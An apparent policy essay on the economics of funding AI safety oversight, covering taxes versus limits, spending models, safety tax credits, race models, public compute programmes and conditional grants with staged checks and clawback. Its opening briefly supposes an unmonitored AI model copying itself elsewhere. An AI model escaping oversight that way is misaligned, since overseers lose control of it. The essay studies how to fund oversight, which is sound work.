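Whether a tax or a limit is better for AI depends on what the regulator taxes. In the running example, each extra percentage point of accident probability adds $200m to expected harm, whether it is the first or the tenth, so Weitzman's argument favours a tax on the probability. But a regulator cannot observe the probability. It would have to tax something like unmonitored hours, and the probability might rise steeply with those. A few unmonitored hours could be harmless, while a few hundred could give a model time to copy itself elsewhere. A regulator that suspects such a threshold has good reason to prefer a limit.

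### How much safety is worth buying

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tries to estimate what a whole country should spend to prevent the most extreme harm, human extinction, which neither the tax rule nor the subsidy determines. He starts from Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a disease that carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large.

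His basic formula is

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The share of GDP to spend is s. On the right, η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of average consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10m, or 180 years of consumption. With a 1% risk and a cautious 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so spending should be about 1.8% of GDP.

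The full model produces much bigger numbers. In its baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

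| Change to the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5m | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with the main assumptions drawn at random. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. If spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, the best amount falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

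That makes the effectiveness of spending, for which Jones has no data, the weakest point in the estimate. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, asks what the money would buy, and doubts that anyone can separate investment in safety from decisions about how intensively to develop AI. He also questions the surveys of AI researchers behind the risk estimates, since the answers may depend on how the questions are framed. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) points out that people in the field often accuse one another of making the risk worse. If some of them are right, part of the spending would increase the risk, which Jones's model does not allow.

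Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should spend much more on reducing the risk but doubts that it will. She compares AI with asteroids, another danger that could kill everyone. By her rough calculation, the United States has spent about $3bn to reduce the ten-year chance of losing its population by 0.0012 percentage points, which implies a value of $0.75m per life, compared with $7.5m in Jones's model. Perhaps people do not regard extinction as the sum of individual deaths, or find small probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also let others pay, since an asteroid defence that protects one country protects them all. She expects this problem to be worse with AI, because a country that holds back also gives up immediate economic gains.

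Current spending is far below these figures. DT Next reported an estimate by Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, that the world spent a little over $100m in a year on reducing existential risk from AI, or 0.03% of what Jones thinks could be justified. McAleese used grant databases, so his estimate probably omits much of what AI companies spend on their own staff and computing.

Jones's valuation also shows a practical limit of the Pigouvian tax. At $10m a life, a 1% chance of killing all 340 million Americans is an expected loss of $34tn, more than a year of US GDP. No developer could pay that in advance, so the tax would amount to a ban. Governments that want development to continue would have to use rules or public money for risks of this size.

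Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. This would make large training runs more expensive, but it would not reward careful developers. It could also discourage oversight, because monitoring uses GPUs too. If the $50m in the running example were all spent on computing, a 10% tax would raise the cost to $55m and the gap to $35m, unless the government exempted chips used for monitoring.

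### Tax credits for safety work

The most developed subsidy proposals in the United States work through the tax code. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) is a two-page plan for a 25% credit on research into AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a publicly available risk management policy. The credit would expire after ten years. The group set out to persuade Republicans to include it in that year's budget reconciliation package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

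If all $50m of oversight in the running example qualified, the credit would be worth $12.5m and leave a gap of $17.5m. A 60% credit would close the gap. A sketch on the forum LessWrong, *Tax incentives for AI safety*, proposes letting companies deduct an extra 50% of their safety costs from taxable profit. At the US federal tax rate of 21%, this would save the developer $5.25m, less than the 25% credit despite the higher percentage. A company with no taxable profit gets nothing from either scheme that year, unless the law lets it claim the credit in cash.

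The requirement to beat last year's spending is meant to avoid paying for work that would have happened anyway. The plan doesn't specify whether the credit would then apply to all of the spending or only the increase. If it applied to all of it, a developer that went from $50m to $51m would get $12.75m, nearly all of it for work it was already doing. The same developer would get $250,000 if the credit applied only to the increase.

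Subsidising only the increase in spending has its own drawback, because it rewards uneven spending. A developer that starts from nothing and spends $50m every year receives $12.5m in the first year and nothing after that. If it instead spent $100m every other year and nothing in between, it would receive $25m each time. Uneven spending may be tolerable for research projects, but a model needs supervision throughout its training, whichever tax year that falls in.

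The credit is also better suited to inventing oversight methods than to using them. Publication lets competitors copy methods that the public helped pay for, which directly addresses the appropriability problem. A developer that only runs an existing monitor on a new model has little to publish and might not qualify as doing research.

Arbel's model for a safety credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of new treatments followed, and he thinks the credit redirected money that the companies already had. But the law also gave successful drugs seven years of market exclusivity, so it is impossible to tell from the approvals what the credit achieved alone. Officials could also tell fairly easily which drugs qualified, because they could count the patients.

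Officials would find it much harder to decide what counts as AI safety. Arbel considers this the most serious objection to a credit, and notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise simply because models become more capable. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation covers eight areas, including data privacy and collaboration between people and AI, where much of the work would help sell the product anyway.

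Arbel replies that companies already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so it would make no economic sense to build elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially at the risk of a scandal. That is a fair answer to the worry about diverted money, but it does not address relabelling, which needs no elaborate scheme. If a company described $50m of ordinary product testing as safety work, a 25% credit would pay it $12.5m. Arbel and his co-author propose attestations and audits to prevent abuse, and these would have to be good enough to catch relabelling.

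He also suggests a credit for customers, perhaps 10% of what they pay for AI services with a safety certificate. The credit would give foreign developers a reason to qualify too, much as foreign appliance makers redesigned their products to meet American energy-efficiency standards. But it could cost far more than the oversight requires. On $10bn of sales, the Treasury would give up $1bn, while the developer in the running example needs only $30m.

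The tax code may be better suited to narrower, more visible problems. Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, proposes tax incentives to limit hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and copyright infringement. Unlike catastrophic accidents, both happen often enough to be counted.

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose combining the two credits with a penalty. The government would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects. If the developer in the running example already received $30m a year in ordinary research tax breaks, the threat of losing them unless it bought the oversight would close the gap just as a new $30m subsidy would, and the Treasury would pay nothing extra. The threat works only on developers with enough tax benefits to lose.

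## How subsidies act when developers compete

A subsidy to one developer also affects its rivals, which may speed up, cut corners or leave the race. Two formal models cover these reactions. In one, developers race to build a dangerous technology, and in the other, a single developer sells access to its AI model to competing companies.

### A race between developers

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, start with a government or cloud company that sets the price of compute. The developers then choose, all at the same moment, how much compute to buy and how to split it between performance and safety:

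p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α ÷ p^θ

X_p and X_s are the compute a developer uses for performance (p) and safety (s). B and A measure how productive that compute is, and the exponents β and α describe how well each kind of work scales. If β is one half, four times the compute doubles performance. Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so an s of 99 means 99 to 1, or a 1% chance of disaster. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. When θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster.

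A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all developers. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, and a disaster destroys the prize for everyone. Each developer maximises

u = σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (X_s + X_p)

where σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, q is the developer's chance of winning a prize worth 1, d is what it loses in a disaster, and r is the price of compute. Its safety spending also protects its rivals' stakes, but it gets nothing for that.

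The model has no neat algebraic solution, so Jensen and colleagues solved it numerically and tested their claims on many combinations of parameter values. Their results are patterns observed in those tests, not proven theorems.

### When cheaper compute raises risk

If the developers are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely only when

θ > α ÷ β

Multiplying both kinds of spending by c multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both one half and a developer quadruples its compute without changing the split. If θ is 2, its safety odds halve, and a 1% chance of disaster becomes about 2%. If θ is one half, the odds improve by 41%, and the same 1% chance falls to about 0.7%.

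Subsidizing compute without conditions therefore raises risk when systems become dangerous faster than safety work can keep up, which is the case that worries people most about advanced AI. In that case, the GPU tax that Jones mentions would make developers safer, even though they would pay more for monitoring. When θ is low, the tax would do harm.

Nobody has measured θ for frontier systems. The closest evidence Jensen and colleagues cite is that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improve similarly with size, but harmlessness in a chatbot is a poor guide to whether developers can control a much more capable system.

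### Subsidising the leader or the laggard

A government could also give a discount on compute to just one developer. If the discount is large enough, the chance of disaster falls towards zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the recipient can spend the extra compute on safety. A smaller discount may raise that chance, because the recipient is still racing. Even a large discount may fail if the developer wants advanced AI quickly whether or not it has a rival.

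For moderate discounts, the best recipient depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues illustrate this with one developer that is twice as productive as the other, and a subsidy that halves the recipient's compute price. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, but helping the leader would push the laggard to cut corners, so it is better to help the laggard. When θ is higher, narrowing the gap encourages both to cut corners, so it is better to help the leader. When θ is very high, it is best to subsidise neither. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, the leader is the better recipient whenever θ is above −1, that is, unless better performance makes safety much easier.

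Some experimental evidence supports the worry about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. Players who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, and players who were ahead chose it less.

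The result came from an exploratory analysis, done after the data had failed to support the planned hypotheses. The setbacks also hurt only the player. A more robust finding was that players were more likely to act unsafely after their opponent had done so. If developers behave the same way, paying one to be careful might make the other more careful too.

In the race model, funding the developer that takes safety most seriously is not always a government's safest choice. Suppose one developer correctly believes that safety is expensive, while its rival thinks it is cheap. When only the winner can cause a disaster, funding the first developer is safer if the disagreement is large enough, but funding the overconfident rival is sometimes safer if the disagreement is moderate. When any developer can cause a disaster, even a large disagreement does not guarantee that funding the cautious developer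 is safer.

Developers may also differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, and it is then often better to subsidise the one with less to lose. The more cautious developer will not sacrifice much safety when it falls behind, but the less cautious one will, so relieving the pressure on the less cautious one does more good.

### A grant with and without conditions

One obvious policy, which Jensen and colleagues leave to future work, is a contract that offers cheaper compute in return for a commitment to safety. A hypothetical case with two developers shows how much that commitment can matter.

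Each developer has $200m of compute and cannot get more. The developers divide $1bn of profit in proportion to the compute they spend on performance. Each also faces the accident from the running example and can again pay at most $5bn in damages. The $50m of extra oversight would multiply the 1% chance of an accident by 0.6. Suppose too that this chance rises in proportion to performance compute, as it roughly does in the race model when θ is 2 and β is one half.

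Without a subsidy, neither developer pays for the oversight, because moving $50m of compute from performance to oversight would cost a developer $71m in profit and save it only $27.5m in expected damages.

The government now offers each developer $40m of compute. It can attach no conditions, or it can require the developer to spend the compute on the extra oversight and add $10m of its own.

| | No grant | Unconditional grant | Matching grant |
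|---|---|---|---|
| Performance compute, each | $200m | $240m | $190m |
| Extra oversight, each | None | None | $50m |
| Profit, each | $500m | $500m | $500m |
| Chance of an accident, each | 1% | 1.2% | 0.57% |
| Expected harm from both | $400m | $480m | $228m |

Both developers spend the entire unconditional grant on performance. Neither gains an advantage, because both receive the same amount, but a developer that spent its grant on oversight instead would lose $58m in profit to save $31.5m in damages. The grants cost taxpayers $80m and increase expected harm by $80m.

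Under the matching grant, oversight costs each developer about $13m in profit and saves it $21.5m, so both accept the grant regardless of what they expect the other to do.

This works because the developers are short of compute. In the race model itself, each developer already buys all the compute that is worth its price, so an unconditional gift of cash would not change its choices, but a lower price for compute would.

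The matching grant can increase the risk of an accident if the developer would have bought the oversight anyway. Suppose that, without the grant, such a developer would have $150m left for performance and a 0.45% chance of an accident. The grant frees $40m of its compute, which it moves to performance, and the chance rises to 0.57% even though the developer has met every condition.

Developers can also take compute away from customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that divide compute between capability research, safety and customers. When all three have to raise their safety share from 5% to 25%, they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75%, a figure taken from an illustrative scenario, to 54%. If safety research instead becomes more productive, the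 labs race faster and lose 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

Gan's model leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, so it probably overstates how readily labs would abandon customers. Labs may also have less compute to take from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one frontier lab's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A funder could cap capability research as a condition of the grant, but the developer would want more money.

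### A provider and its clients

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a different kind of competition, in which one provider sells access to a language model to several client companies that use it to make competing products. Its analysis covers common, smaller failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and excludes catastrophic risk.

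The companies move in four stages, each looking ahead to the later ones:

1. The provider decides how much safety training data to collect (n).
2. Each client bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety data of its own to add (k).
4. The clients decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

A client's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^g

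where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, and g is how quickly more data prevents them. ρ (rho), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data suits the client's work. If ρ is one half, 10,000 of the provider's data points are worth 100 of the client's own.

In the basic version, clients pay for all accidents. The provider benefits from safety only because clients will pay more for a safer model.

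How much more depends on the bargaining. Each client negotiates separately and takes the other deals as given. If the talks fail, the client goes back to working without the model and the provider loses that client's fee. These are their outside options. The agreed fee maximises

(client's gain)^(1 − φ) × (provider's gain)^φ

where each gain is the improvement over the outside option and φ (phi) is the provider's bargaining power. With a flat subscription, the provider gets a fraction φ of the joint gain. It gets less if it charges by the token, because that raises the client's cost on every sale.

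The provider may therefore invest too little. Suppose some safety training would cost the provider $6m and benefit each of ten clients by $1m. If φ is one half, fees rise by only $5m in total, so the provider does not do the training, even though the industry would gain $4m from it. The clients would be willing to cover the $1m shortfall together, but each negotiates alone. A subsidy of slightly more than $1m would make the training profitable for the provider.

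Clients will also do some of the work themselves. Each has a target for its total safety data:

T = (g × b × v ÷ λ)^(1/(1+g))

Here v is how much profit the client loses when its unit cost rises, and λ is the price of a data point. The client adds k = T − n^ρ, or nothing if the provider has passed the target.

This can prevent a subsidy to the provider from improving safety. Suppose T is 300, ρ is one half, and the provider has collected 10,000 points. These count as 100, so the client adds 200. If a subsidy leads the provider to collect 40,000 points, they count as 200, and the client adds only 100, which keeps the total at 300. The provider would have to collect more than 90,000 points before the product became safer.

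Competition between the clients increases safety investment. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so clients generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. This does not mean they invest too much, because the comparison leaves out harm to accident victims.

### Comparing audits, fines and subsidies

| Policy | When it increases total safety investment | Main drawback |
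|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for clients' products | When it is above the level the market already reaches | Clients may stop using the model |
| Audited minimum for the provider | When the provider's work alone would exceed the existing total | The provider may leave the market |
| Higher fines for accidents | When more training can prevent the accidents | Lower profits and slower adoption |
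| Subsidy to clients | When clients do some safety work themselves | Cost to taxpayers |
| Subsidy to the provider | When clients rely entirely on the provider | Otherwise it replaces the clients' own spending |

An audited minimum that is too low to improve safety can still save money, because one provider does work that every client would otherwise repeat. Tsoy also finds that a weak minimum never reduces safety, whereas it could in an earlier model with one client and no bargaining. But he assumes perfect enforcement, with audits good enough and fines large enough that nobody cheats.

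Moving existing liability from clients to the provider does not change safety in this model. The provider raises its fees to cover the expected liability costs, and everyone's profits and investments stay the same.

Clients do not always gain from a subsidy to their supplier. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), a compute subsidy leads the provider to charge less for fine-tuning, which adapts its model to a client's needs, but clients can still earn lower profits because they spend more on preparing data and running the model. When compute is already fairly cheap, the subsidy can benefit everyone.

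### Where the models disagree

The two models make opposite predictions about competition and cheap compute. In the race model, competition leads developers to neglect safety. Tsoy argues that adding more providers to his model would lower their fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety, provided clients find it costly to switch.

Cheaper compute can increase risk in the race model. In Tsoy's model, however, safety investment rises or stays the same when the AI costs less to run, because clients sell more and so have more accidents to prevent.

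The models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about safety. Tsoy assumes that more safety data never makes the AI less useful, and that a more capable AI is no harder to make safe. This resembles the race model with a low θ, where cheaper compute also helps. Tsoy's assumptions seem reasonable for everyday errors that annoy customers, but the race model is the better guide to the rare and very large accidents that developers have least reason to prevent.

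Real developers can move compute between uses, as developers in the race model can. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. But developers in the model can also buy as much compute as they like at the going price, whereas Anthropic says in the filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded the available capacity. During a shortage, a discount may do little, while a grant of computing time could have a large effect.

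Other assumptions in the model fit less well. It assumes a single winner, but several frontier developers earn money at once. It also assumes that developers know one another's abilities and beliefs, and it treats safety and performance as separate purchases. As Gan points out, safety research can also advance capability, so a matching grant for it could pay directly for performance.

Tsoy describes providers, clients and fees realistically, but he assumes that AI never drives client companies out of business, which may not remain true. He also assumes that accidents don't directly damage the provider's reputation, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach. Access fees would not have rewarded OpenAI for preventing that breach, because the models had no clients yet.

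## Public funding and compute for oversight

The matching grant in the two-developer example paid for oversight of particular training runs, but governments mostly spend their AI safety money on research into how oversight could work. They also give away supercomputer time with few safety conditions.

### Buying research or buying use

A research grant can make oversight cheaper for every developer that later adopts the method it funds, which lowers C in the inequality. A grant for using oversight pays one developer to supervise one model, which raises S.

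In the running example, oversight saves the developer $20m in damages, so the developer would buy it without a subsidy if research cut its cost from $50m to $20m. If ten developers were in the same position, paying each of them the $30m gap would cost $300m, and the funder would have to pay again for the next generation of models. A $36m research programme would be cheaper if it had more than a 12% chance of finding a way to do the oversight for $20m.

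Partial success is worth much less. If the cost fell only to $30m, a $10m gap would remain and all ten developers would still decline. Research may also lead to methods that work better but cost more, and it does not help with a model already in training.

The public grant that comes closest to paying for the use of oversight went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The grant helps build a model with a built-in overseer, but as a research project. It does not pay a commercial developer to supervise a model the developer would have trained anyway.

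Ordinary research tax relief in the United States and Britain can cover salaries and rented computing, so it probably already pays for some oversight work inside companies. But it covers capabilities work on the same terms, so it gives developers no reason to prefer oversight.

### The Alignment Project

The largest dedicated public programme is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend and remain under human control. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts the first round at over £27m (about $36m) for more than 60 projects. This is less than the $50m one developer would spend on one model in the running example.

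Governments supply only part of the money. The coalition includes the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and two British research funders, UKRI and ARIA, but also Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic and investment funds. OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth of the total. Given the appropriability problem, we would expect a developer to avoid paying for research its rivals can use. OpenAI paid anyway, although £5.6m is a very small sum for the company.

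Grants range from £50,000 to £1m and average roughly £450,000. Recipients can also get cloud computing, credits for commercial models, and advice from AISI's researchers. The subjects include economics, learning theory and cognitive science. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should be made to forget.

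UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage selection process. Applicants first sent a short proposal, which AISI judged on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the strength of the team. AISI received more than 800 proposals and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to improve its plan with an AISI researcher. A panel that excluded those researchers assessed the revised plans, and 60 teams, about one in thirteen applicants, won funding.

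Companies could apply, subject to extra terms, so the guidance does not exclude frontier developers. But in *Our priority research areas*, the UK AISI asks for answers to research questions, such as how to stop an AI system that is attempting a dangerous action. Running an existing monitor for longer would not answer such a question.

In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round of the programme for that summer. AISI has since said that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

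Private funding has meanwhile grown much larger, and the public share of the field's funding is shrinking. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder in the field, gave about $12m to technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the British launch. Now called Coefficient Giving, it has promised $160m to a single research organisation, Resolution. This money is also for research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says it will pay for researchers and computing but "no large training runs".

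### Public supercomputers

Public computing programmes seem a more natural way to influence AI training, since a government that owns the machine can decide how people use it, but the four best-known programmes hardly use that power.

| Programme | Capacity | Main users | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (US) | About 5,000 H100 chips' worth at its 2024 launch | Universities, nonprofits, public agencies, small firms with federal grants | The first call favoured safety as a research subject |
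| AI Research Resource (UK) | 5,448 Nvidia chips at the main site, plus a Cambridge system | Researchers, public bodies, companies | Applicants explain how they will handle ethical issues |
| AI factories (EU) | 19 sites | Startups, smaller companies, researchers | Entry-level applications get an eligibility and technical check |
| CalCompute (California) | None yet | Undecided | Undecided |

The American programme, usually called NAIRR, pools computing from federal agencies and more than 25 private partners. The estimate of its starting capacity comes from CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, which converted a mixture of hardware into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) counts over 800 projects since the launch. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF is now turning the pilot into a permanent service, with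 $35m over five years for a centre to run it. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reports that it is also spending $100m on regional hubs, starting with ten.

In its first call for proposals, the NAIRR Pilot gave preference to work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including testing models and making them easier to interpret. But a team training an ordinary model for medical research did not have to supervise the training in any particular way. The later call described in ALCF's *NAIRR Program* lists safety as one of many subjects, alongside farming and manufacturing.

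Britain comes closest to making public compute conditional on oversight. The UK government's 2026 *AI open access call* offered about 8m GPU hours (one GPU hour is one hour on one AI chip), with up to 1.4m for a single project. It prioritised scientific subjects such as fusion, materials and medical research. Assessors scored each proposal partly on how the team would manage ethical and responsible-research issues. This gives applicants a reason to describe their plans well, but the call does not mention anyone checking the training itself.

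EuroHPC JU (2025), the EU's supercomputing partnership, counts 19 AI factories, which combine supercomputers with training and advice, and 13 "antennas", which give companies in other countries a local point of access. According to access rules presented by EuroHPC JU (2025), smaller companies pay nothing, and industrial users can have up to 30% of the partnership's computing time. A 2024 EU regulation describes the original aim as helping startups in "trustworthy AI" train their models. But EuroHPC JU promises a decision on small requests within two working days (*Playground Access AI Factories*), and LUMI promises one within four for requests of up to 50,000 GPU hours (*Access calls for AI Factories*). Neither deadline leaves enough time to assess an oversight plan properly.

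California can still decide who may use CalCompute and on what terms. A consortium must give the California Legislature a plan for CalCompute by 1 January 2027, including a process for deciding which users and projects to support. Under the law, CalCompute should advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but the details are left to the consortium. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reported that the consortium was still preparing its survey of the state's computing resources at the start of December. The plan could make supervised training a condition of access from the first day, though the legislature would also have to pay for the machines.

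#### How they compare with private spending

None of these programmes could supply enough computing for a frontier developer's oversight. At a hypothetical $3 per GPU hour, the $50m of oversight in the running example would take nearly 17m GPU hours if all the money went on computing. That is twice the GPU hours budgeted for the whole British call, twelve times its largest award, and more than a third of what its main supercomputer, Isambard-AI, can provide in a year.

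The gap in hardware is even wider. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial tally, puts the largest American AI data centres at about 4.1m H100 equivalents, based on figures from the research group Epoch AI. Isambard-AI has roughly 1/760 of that. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes a plan to expand public capacity twentyfold by 2030 with an extra £1bn. In the tally's units, the target is 420 AI-exaflops, less than 3% of what the American sites already have.

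In money, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740bn of capital spending between them for 2026, going by the company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Britain's extra £1bn would last them about 16 hours. (Some of the $740bn has nothing to do with AI, but removing that part would not change the picture.)

### How a conditional compute grant could work

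A grant for oversight would need stronger terms than these programmes have. Most of the terms already exist somewhere, and a government could combine them as follows:

1. The developer applies, stating what oversight it already plans and what it would add with the grant. The Challenge Fund, a smaller British scheme described in UK AISI's *Grants*, asks for research that would not happen without its money.
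2. The developer and the funder agree an oversight plan, with a minimum amount of supervision and a minimum score on planted faults. The Alignment Project's four weeks of joint work on each proposal would be a reasonable model.
3. The funder releases the compute in stages. Coefficient Giving does something similar with Resolution, which gets $52m of its $160m only if it hires successfully and needs the computing.
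4. An evaluator that the funder has chosen checks each stage. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, after a progress report, and a compute funder could likewise wait for the evaluator's result before paying for the stage.
5. If the evaluator finds that the developer faked its oversight, the funder stops the grant and demands the earlier payments back, a step known as clawback.

The last three steps make cheating much less profitable. In the earlier example, the reward is $30m and faking costs $2m. Suppose an evaluator catches half of all fakes and the grant has five equal stages.

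| Terms | Most a dishonest developer can expect to gain |
|---|---|
| One payment after one check | $13m |
| Five payments, and the grant ends at the first fake caught | $5m |
| The same, with clawback of earlier payments | $2.6m |
| The same, plus a $5.2m deposit that a cheat forfeits | Nothing |

Without clawback, the developer does best by faking every stage until it is caught. Clawback would limit the faking to the first stage, when the developer has no earlier payments to lose, and the deposit removes the incentive to fake that stage too.

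These figures assume that each check succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the evaluator misses a trick in the first stage because it does not understand it, it will probably miss it in the other four. Changing the evaluator or the planted faults between stages would help.

Clawback is also awkward when the grant is computing time. A developer cannot hand back GPU hours it has used, so the contract would have to put a cash value on them, and a failed startup might be unable to pay. Paying in arrears protects the funder better, but the developer then needs other computing to get started.

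British subsidy rules would limit the size of the grant. Under the 2026 call, public compute could cover at most 60% of a medium-sized company's costs for industrial research. For $50m of oversight, that is the $30m needed to close the gap. For work closer to a finished product, the limit fell to 35%, or $17.5m. A frontier training run looks more like the second kind of work, so the largest permitted grant would leave the developer $12.5m short. The call listed no percentage for large companies.

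### Evidence on whether subsidies add anything

No study has measured how much oversight work grants produce beyond what recipients would have done anyway, because no oversight grants have been made. The closest evidence comes from research subsidies in other industries, where several good studies compare firms that narrowly qualified for a subsidy with firms that narrowly missed it.

In *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?*, Bronzini and Iachini (2014) studied a grant programme in northern Italy. They found no significant increase in investment among the subsidised firms as a whole. Small firms raised their investment by about as much as they received, while larger firms apparently spent the grants on projects they would have paid for themselves.

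In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell studied small American energy companies that applied for Department of Energy grants. She found that an early award of about $150,000 increased a company's chance of later raising venture capital from 10% to 19%. The effect was stronger for companies short of money.

Tax relief shows a similar pattern. *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2016) examined what happened when Britain changed the company size limit for generous research tax relief. Among companies near the limit, a 10% fall in the after-tax cost of research led to about 26% more research. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues suspect the response was so large because these companies had trouble raising money.

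Frontier developers are very large, and investors have been eager to fund them. If they behaved like the larger Italian firms, a plain oversight grant would add almost nothing. A grant might do better than that, because a company usually wants to do its own research and may go ahead without help, whereas the developer in the running example has worked out that the extra oversight loses it $30m. If the funder can identify oversight that loses the developer money, nearly all of the subsidy should go to work that would not otherwise happen. This is hard to do, because a developer that was already planning the oversight has a strong incentive not to say so in its application.

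Relabelling is common too. China gives large tax cuts to companies whose research spending passes a threshold, and *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 24% of the research spending these companies reported was relabelled from other expenses. At that rate, $12m of the $50m a developer claimed for oversight would have gone to something else. Chen and colleagues also found that when relabelling is widespread, a threshold works better than a payment for every dollar spent. This favours a grant that pays a fixed sum for reaching a verified standard.

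Money for oversight research may raise salaries instead of producing more work. Austan Goolsbee, in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), found that American research spending pushed up scientists' pay, and that studies that ignored this could overstate the effect of the spending by 30% to 50%. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, and Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms. But the Alignment Project turned away more than 700 proposals, so at least some people were available to do more work, though it is unclear how good that work would have been.

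The British programmes could produce better evidence cheaply. AISI could follow the 41 shortlisted projects that it rejected and see how many went ahead without its support. The 2026 compute call would give a cleaner comparison, because it allowed the organisers to choose among middle-ranked applications partly at random. Comparing the later results of applicants who won and lost that lottery would give a fair estimate of what the free computing achieved.

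### Why a frontier developer might refuse

Developers will claim a subsidy only if it is worth the trouble. Public supercomputers are far too small to interest the largest developers, even during a shortage, and their operators can interrupt a project. Under the British call, operators could pause any user's access for urgent national needs. A funder would want a similar right to halt a run whose overseers had failed a check, but a company with a release date to meet might turn down $30m rather than accept that condition.

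Startups and universities have much less choice. For a European startup with no chips of its own, free computing time at an AI factory may decide whether it can train a model at all, and it would probably accept an oversight condition in return. Governments could introduce such a condition immediately at little cost. But the models involved are mostly small, and the very large accidents that developers neglect are much more likely to come from companies that don't need free computing time. To reach those companies, a government would have to offer cash or buy time from the commercial cloud companies that already supply them.

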